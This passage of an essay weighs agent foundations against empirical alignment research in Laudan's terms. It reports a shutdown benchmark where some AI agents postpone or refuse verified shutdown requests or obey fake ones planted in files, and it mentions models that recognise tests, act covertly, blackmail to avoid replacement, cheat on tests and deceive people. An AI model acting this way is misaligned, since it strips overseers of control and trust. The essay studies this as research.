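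Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tried to remove another source of doubt, which is whether the request is genuine. Thornley is one of the authors, so the theorems and the tests now have an author in common. They took records of AI agents at work on programming tasks, inserted a shutdown request partway through, and recorded what the model did next. It could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. They tested seven current models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, which makes

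$$7 \times 50 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10 = 63{,}000$$

tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which are standard sets of programming tasks, and in 1.4% on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. No model complied in every case.

On SWE-chat, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine, so those refusals were not misunderstandings about who was asking. In one case, Kimi K3 verified the request and postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". However, in about 18% of the SWE-chat failures whose stated reasons the researchers classified, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a slip than resistance. Biyani and colleagues warn that the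 reasons a model gives may not be its real motives.

Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5%. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a rate of 23%, compared with zero when it could check signatures. The researchers also planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, and Qwen for none. A model that stops for anyone isn't under its operators' control either. The 2015 paper avoided this problem by assuming that the programmers held the button.

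The tests keep the requirement that an agent stop when the right person tells it to, and they can detect some ways of avoiding a shutdown, such as carrying on with the task. They drop most of the other requirements. Neither study tests whether a model would build new agents that obey shutdown commands, repair a broken safety measure, or manipulate people into not requesting a shutdown. ShutdownMod tests whether models stop for forged requests, but not whether they would try to cause their own shutdown. It also doesn't execute the models' commands after the request, so it can't measure how well a compliant model does its job.

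The tests have also replaced a question about incentives with one about behaviour. Soares and colleagues wanted a system with no incentive to resist, so they would have rejected one that complied only because it saw no way to escape. A model that stops in every test might have no incentive to resist, but it might also have learned to stop when a message looks like those in its training, or have recognised the test. This last explanation is less likely for the SWE-chat tests, which outside judges found harder to recognise as tests than the benchmark ones.

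### Where the problems stand

The table shows the status of each problem in October 2026, judged by the standards of the programme that posed it. "Restated" means that researchers have replaced the problem with a different question, and "set aside" means that the tests described above leave it out. Nobody had solved the problem marked "set aside", so it is an abandoned question and not a Kuhn loss.

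| Problem | Programme | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements | Agent foundations | Partly solved | Logical induction meets many of the requirements but is impractical |
| What would happen if an agent acted differently | Agent foundations | Open | No accepted method avoids the \$5 and \$10 problem |
| How programs that read each other's code can cooperate safely | Agent foundations | Solved | There is a proof for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma |
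| How players can learn to predict each other | Agent foundations | Solved | Reflective oracles work for players with unlimited computing power |
| How to trust a smarter successor | Agent foundations | Open | There are only partial results in simplified models |
| How to keep a search from producing agents with their own goals | Agent foundations | Open | Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem without a solution |
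| How to find what a goal refers to in a machine's model of the world | Agent foundations | Restated | Interpretability researchers look for concepts inside trained models |
| How to give an agent no incentive to resist or cause shutdown | Agent foundations | Open, and restated for tests | Thornley shows which conditions an agent must violate; tests measure whether models stop |
| How to make an agent build only agents that also obey shutdown | Agent foundations | Set aside | Utility indifference fails here, and the shutdown tests don't cover it |
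| How to train models on goals that people can judge but not define | Empirical | Partly solved | Human feedback works where people can recognise good results |
| How to stop models from acting covertly | Empirical | Partly solved | Rates fell by about 97%, perhaps partly because models recognised the tests |
| How to find a model's hidden goals | Empirical | Partly solved | Three of four teams found a goal that researchers had planted |
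| How to make models stop for genuine requests and ignore false ones | Empirical | Partly solved | Most models usually comply when they can check a signature |
| How to keep capable models within their permissions | Empirical | Open | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over this |
| How to know whether models behave the same outside tests | Empirical | Open | Models can recognise tests and change their behaviour |

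## Whether empirical alignment research can be said to have done better

Few people claim outright that empirical research has solved more problems than agent foundations. But many have commented on how well each has gone, and some of their comments are easy to misread.

### What researchers say about the record

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that an unpublished research project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. The project, which was separate from agent foundations, sought a new practical basis for AI that would not rely on gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks.

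In the same update, MIRI named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, both from agent foundations, as its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses.

MIRI later became more pessimistic about the whole field. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that there had been little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most of the field was working on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties". MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had lost hope of a technical solution in time and gained some hope of agreements between governments. That year it closed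 its agent foundations team, as Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). By December, MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

None of this amounts to saying that empirical research has done better, since MIRI thought that neither programme was on course to succeed.

Some people who know agent foundations well rate it more highly. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one MIRI employee gave the personal opinion that the team was "a slam dunk at the time". John Wentworth, who studies how agents form abstractions, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most other alignment researchers work on problems because they are easy. In a comment on his essay, a researcher whom MIRI once supported wrote that any serious approach to alignment depends on the broad goals of agent foundations.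 The commenter thought that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people wrongly concluded that this whole kind of research was doomed.

Defenders of empirical work mostly claim progress on present models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described large improvements over 2025 but called the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem "to this day". *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, expresses the same two views. Someone who thinks agent foundations posed the important questions could agree with both.

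*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* comes closer to a comparison. It points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often from crude tricks, and predicts that progress in alignment will too. But it bases this prediction about methods on progress in making AI more capable, and doesn't compare what the two programmes have solved.

None of these writers uses Laudan's terms or counts solved problems, so applying his account to their dispute means asking a question they haven't asked.

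### Rivals or complements

Laudan's anomalies depend on a viable rival, so we need to know whether these programmes are rivals. Phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's chemistry were rivals because nobody could consistently accept both. The theorems about logical induction, however, are consistent with the finding that training reduced covert actions in o3.

The two programmes also mostly work on different problems. Where they overlap, as with shutdown, experimenters have changed the question from what an ideal agent would want to what a particular model does. The theorems therefore don't predict how a model will behave in a test, and a model that shuts down in a test doesn't contradict them.

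People disagree about how much empirical alignment research and agent foundations have in common, partly because they define "alignment" differently. *PSA*, a 2026 post, defines it narrowly as making superintelligent AI follow human values or instructions, which few people in AI safety work on directly. A commenter on the post used a broader definition, which includes work on existing models if its lessons are likely to carry over to stronger ones, and estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". Most empirical research has a different subject from agent foundations under the narrow definition, but under the broader one they are different approaches to the same problem.

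Empirical research and agent foundations could also help each other. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that AI systems could most safely take over research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. Researchers could then use large amounts of this work to help automate conceptual research, which is harder to check. In that case, success in empirical research would make the problems of agent foundations easier to solve.

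The programmes compete for researchers, money and perhaps time. *A note about differential technological development* argues that the bottleneck in alignment is serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Adding people doesn't speed this up much. A project that improves alignment a little but also brings powerful AI closer may therefore do more harm than good, because it leaves less time for the serial work.

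So the two programmes are rivals over what to pursue, but much less so over what to accept. If they are rivals, a problem that only one of them has solved counts as an anomaly for the other, which doubles the difference between them in Laudan's sum. If they aren't, we can just compare the problems each has solved. The same programme leads either way, as long as we leave out conceptual problems.

### What happened to the dropped problems

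If the whole field gave up agent foundations for empirical research, it would stop working on how to make an agent build only agents that obey shutdown commands, how a machine could trust a smarter successor, and how an agent could compare actions it won't take. Nobody has solved these problems, so, like the mechanical model of the ether, they would be abandoned questions rather than Kuhn losses.

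Agent foundations also has solutions that empirical research lacks, such as the proof that programs which read each other's code can cooperate safely. These look more like possible losses, but an empirical researcher can accept the proof without having any use for it, so the field would lose the result only if people forgot it. Lavoisier's followers, by contrast, could not keep the phlogiston explanation of metals without contradicting their own theory.

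Under Laudan's rule, the unsolved problems don't count against either agent foundations or empirical research, because no rival has solved them. The rule is lenient, since as long as no rival answered it, a field could leave its most important question unanswered for a century without acquiring an anomaly.

The failures still bear on whether the research is worth pursuing. Soares gave three possible explanations for the failure of MIRI's 2017 project: MIRI had done it badly, the subject was very hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The same explanations are possible for agent foundations. The researcher whom MIRI once supported mainly blames MIRI, for poor organisation and too little attention to earlier research. If that's right, a better-run group might do well. If the subject is very hard, more people might help, but perhaps not soon enough. Only the explanation that the theory was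 wrong would suggest that the problems were badly chosen.

Repeated failure weakens the hope that agent foundations alone can make advanced AI safe before someone builds it. But it doesn't show that we can do without the answers, just as an engineer's failure to work out whether a bridge will hold isn't evidence that it will.

### A trial count

The table at the end of the previous section lists nine problems from agent foundations and six from empirical research. Suppose a solved problem gets one point, a partly solved problem gets half a point, and any other problem gets none. Agent foundations has two solved problems and one partly solved, for 2.5 points. Empirical research has four partly solved, for 2 points. These numbers and all that follow are illustrative.

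We could also divide agent foundations into four problems, loosely following Demski and Garrabrant. A merged problem gets half a point if researchers have solved or partly solved some of it:

| Merged problem | What it includes | Points |
|---|---|---|
| How an agent should model a world that it is part of | Unproved mathematical statements, players who predict each other, what a goal refers to | 0.5 |
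| How an agent should choose | What would happen if it acted differently, cooperation between programs | 0.5 |
| How to keep a powerful agent and its successors under control | Trust in a smarter successor, incentives about shutdown, new agents that obey shutdown | 0 |
| How to keep a search from producing agents with their own goals | The same problem as before | 0 |

Agent foundations now has 1 point, although nobody has forgotten any of its results. The lead of empirical research then depends on the division and on how much each programme's problems matter:

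| What matters most | Weight of an agent foundations problem | Weight of an empirical problem | Empirical lead with nine agent foundations problems | Empirical lead with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How present models behave | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| All problems equally | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Safety of far more capable systems | 3 | 1 | −5.5 | −1 |

Empirical research leads under both divisions if present models matter most, and agent foundations leads under both if far more capable systems do. With equal weights, the division decides. If an agent foundations problem matters $w$ times as much as an empirical one, and agent foundations has $s$ points before weighting, empirical research leads when

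$$w < \frac{2}{s}.$$

The break-even weight is therefore 0.8 with nine problems and 2 with four. Supporters of agent foundations could reasonably object that only their problems were merged. If we also merge the six empirical problems into two (how to train models to behave well, and how to find out whether they do), each of the two gets half a point. The two programmes then tie at 1, given four agent foundations problems and equal weights.

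Half points aren't part of Laudan's account either, since he didn't grade solutions. If we count every partial solution as a full one, empirical research leads by 4 to 3 with the original division and equal weights. If we count none of them, agent foundations leads by 2 to 0. The two tie if a partial solution earns two-thirds of a point.

The weights in the bottom row also favour agent foundations rather crudely. The two problems that agent foundations has fully solved are narrow, about a one-shot game and players with unlimited computing power, while finding hidden goals and preventing covert actions could matter a lot in a very capable system. If we give the two narrow problems a weight of 1 and these two empirical problems a weight of 3, empirical research leads by 4 to 3.5 under the original division. Someone who cares only about far more capable systems could therefore still prefer the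 empirical record.

### Results on real systems, and the charge of substitution

The case for empirical research is that it has changed how real systems behave. Leike describes how Anthropic measures this. An auditing model gets a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make the model under test misbehave. Another model then judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing people to avoid being replaced, fell to nearly zero after fairly simple changes to training.

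Early in 2025, models that had received more reinforcement learning (training by reward) were cheating on tests and deceiving people, and Leike wrote an internal memo about his fear that alignment might get worse. The later improvement is better evidence because he was well informed and had feared the opposite.

Leike also has some evidence that the models weren't just getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned. However, Leike works for the company whose models he was grading, and he said he couldn't speak for other companies' models on this point. Eight months later, OpenAI still had to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in tests.

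Wentworth's more general objection is that the field is like a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. To show how this might happen, he imagines two new researchers. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for other work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He produces small but visible results, so he continues and funders support him. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people like Bob, even if Alice's problem was the one that mattered.

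This is a serious difficulty for counting solved problems. A field that moves from hard problems to easy ones will solve more problems, and Laudan's sum will show progress unless we give the easy ones less weight. But we can't tell from Wentworth's model whether this has happened in alignment research. As he says, the easy problems could also be the right ones to work on. He assumes that they mostly aren't and refers readers elsewhere for the argument.

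Wentworth's critics answer that some problems are easier because researchers know enough to make progress on them, which is a good reason to start there. One commenter compares him to the language researchers who insisted that neural networks were only matching patterns and had made no progress on real understanding. This became harder to believe as the networks improved. The comparison shows that work that seems superficial can turn out to be on the right path. But researchers could defend work that leads nowhere in the same way, until someone discovers that it does.

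Leike openly accepts a substitution and argues that it's harmless. He says researchers need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence directly. People can still understand such a model's work, and if human researchers could eventually solve the harder problem, so could the model.

A commenter on his essay replied that copies of one model, or of closely related models, will tend to make the same mistakes. Human scientists catch errors partly because different groups go wrong in different ways. The commenter added that small judgements, such as which results look interesting, occur throughout research, so people can't check each one. Leike's plan could still succeed, but it needs more than models whose work is good on average. The people checking that work also need a way to notice mistakes that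 all the copies share.

Wentworth's test for whether easier work helps with the hard problem is whether it will still be useful once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and much else has changed. He thinks interpretability might pass. If there were about ten times as much time as he expects, he would consider it plausibly on track to handle the core problems. He doesn't usually count interpretability as part of the mainstream work he criticises, but it is an empirical method. The two sides therefore disagree less about the value of experiments in general than about which experimental results will last.

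### Conceptual depth, and the shortage of solutions

The first argument for agent foundations is that empirical results may not last. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but its alignment does not. He thinks this would probably break many of the properties that had made the system safe. If so, we could learn little about the system that matters most from good results on earlier models. A definition or theorem that holds for every sufficiently capable agent would still apply.

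Testing may also be too dangerous at that stage. One commenter on *PSA* argued that to experiment on aligning a superintelligence, people would first have to build the thing that kills them. The commenter thought theoretical work might be very hard and would probably fail, but still preferred it to a fatal experiment. This is a reason not to rely on trial and error with superintelligent systems, but it's a weaker objection to experiments on present models, which people can run safely and which may teach them something about later ones.

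Critics reply that agent foundations has few solutions, and that without experiments its researchers can't easily tell a useful theory from a merely elegant one, since a theorem can be correct and still describe nothing that anyone will build. Another commenter on *PSA* argued that theorists had expected human-level AI to require a deep understanding of intelligence, whereas companies have made enormous progress through trial and error and by using more data and computing power. But some theorists never held that view. One quoted their own writing from ten years earlier, which suggested that large neural networks might reach human-level ability without any new ideas about how intelligence works.

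The commenters also argued about the history of science. One claimed that since the eighteenth century, almost every new branch of science began with trial and error guided by a narrow understanding, and that general theory came later. Others mentioned general relativity, which Einstein developed mainly from theoretical principles before most of the evidence for it existed.

Nuclear reactors, which they also discussed, may be a better comparison. Before anyone had built a working reactor, physicists knew from theory that a chain reaction would grow exponentially if each neutron led, on average, to more than one new neutron. They could not calculate the actual number from first principles, partly because it depended on small impurities in the materials, so they had to measure it to find out how close they were to that threshold. Alignment researchers have plenty of measurements but no agreed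 equivalent of the threshold. This supports the search for one, though it doesn't show that the existing theories are close to finding it.

Agent foundations researchers can also say that a low count is normal for this kind of work. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first ideas about relativity to a theory, and even a failure can teach people something, as Thornley's theorems about shutdown did. This defence is fair, but a programme that was getting nowhere could make it too. To tell a slow programme from a stalled one, funders would need an earlier sign of progress, such as a theoretical concept that correctly predicts something about a trained model. One commenter admitted that it's hard to know whom to fund if good work can be illegible for years, and had no solution.

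### Four versions of the claim

"Empirical research has done better" could mean that it has solved more problems, is progressing faster, achieves more per researcher, or gives us a better chance of safe AI. We need different evidence for each.

To show that empirical alignment research has solved more problems, we would need an agreed list of problems, an agreed way of dividing them, a rule for counting partial solutions, and limits on how much weight each problem can get. In the trial count, either programme could come out ahead, depending on which reasonable choices we made. A longer list might give a clearer answer, especially if it included more empirical results, but both sides would have to accept the problems on it.

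The claim about speed has much better support. Demski and Garrabrant had already described all three of the full or partial solutions from agent foundations in 2019, and none of the programme's other problems on the list has been even partly solved since. Empirical researchers have made progress on covert actions, hidden goals and shutdown requests since 2025 alone. Because agent foundations has no new solutions in this period, empirical research comes out ahead however the problems are divided and whatever positive weights they are given.

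The result could change if we added to the list. If we gave Thornley's theorems half a point as a partial solution, agent foundations would have 0.5 points since 2019, against 1.5 for those three empirical results. Agent foundations would then be ahead only if its problem mattered more than three times as much as each of the empirical ones. We would also need to decide what infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames had solved. The result also depends on the period, because agent foundations was ahead between 2014 and 2019.

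To compare progress per researcher, we would need records of how many people worked on each programme and for how long. The only figures here are rough: the estimate of a few hundred people includes some theorists, and the little over \$7.4 million that MIRI spent in 2020 covered all its work, including moving staff during the pandemic. With equal weights, empirical research has solved more per researcher only if it has used less than 0.8 times as many researcher-years as agent foundations, or less than twice as many if we count agent foundations as four problems. It has probably used far more than that, so agent foundations would have solved more per researcher over the whole period. Since 2019, however, agent foundations has solved nothing on the original list, so its rate for those years would be zero. A full comparison would also include the cost of computing, which is much higher for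 training and testing large models than for proving theorems.

The claim about safe AI is the most important and the hardest to support. Past results help only if the methods continue to work when people can no longer judge a system's output. Researchers can test part of this now by letting a weak supervisor train a stronger model on questions whose answers they know. Suppose the supervisor scores $a$, the strong model scores $b$ after learning from the supervisor, and it would score $c$ after learning from the correct answers. The share of the gap that the method recovers is

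$$\frac{b-a}{c-a}.$$

With scores of 60, 81 and 90, this is 21/30, or 70%. Leike cites this kind of measurement as one reason to think AI systems could take over much of alignment research, because it shows whether a method has improved. But he also says Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers, and those are the tasks where people will most need such methods.

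Researchers would also have to show that the work reduces overall risk after accounting for any effect it has on how quickly companies build and release stronger systems. Better-behaved models are safer to use, but they may also be easier to sell, which could help fund the next generation. The chance of a good outcome also depends on politics. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with large investments in safety and the political will for international coordination. To credit either programme with improving the odds, we would have to compare the risk with and without its work under the same political conditions.
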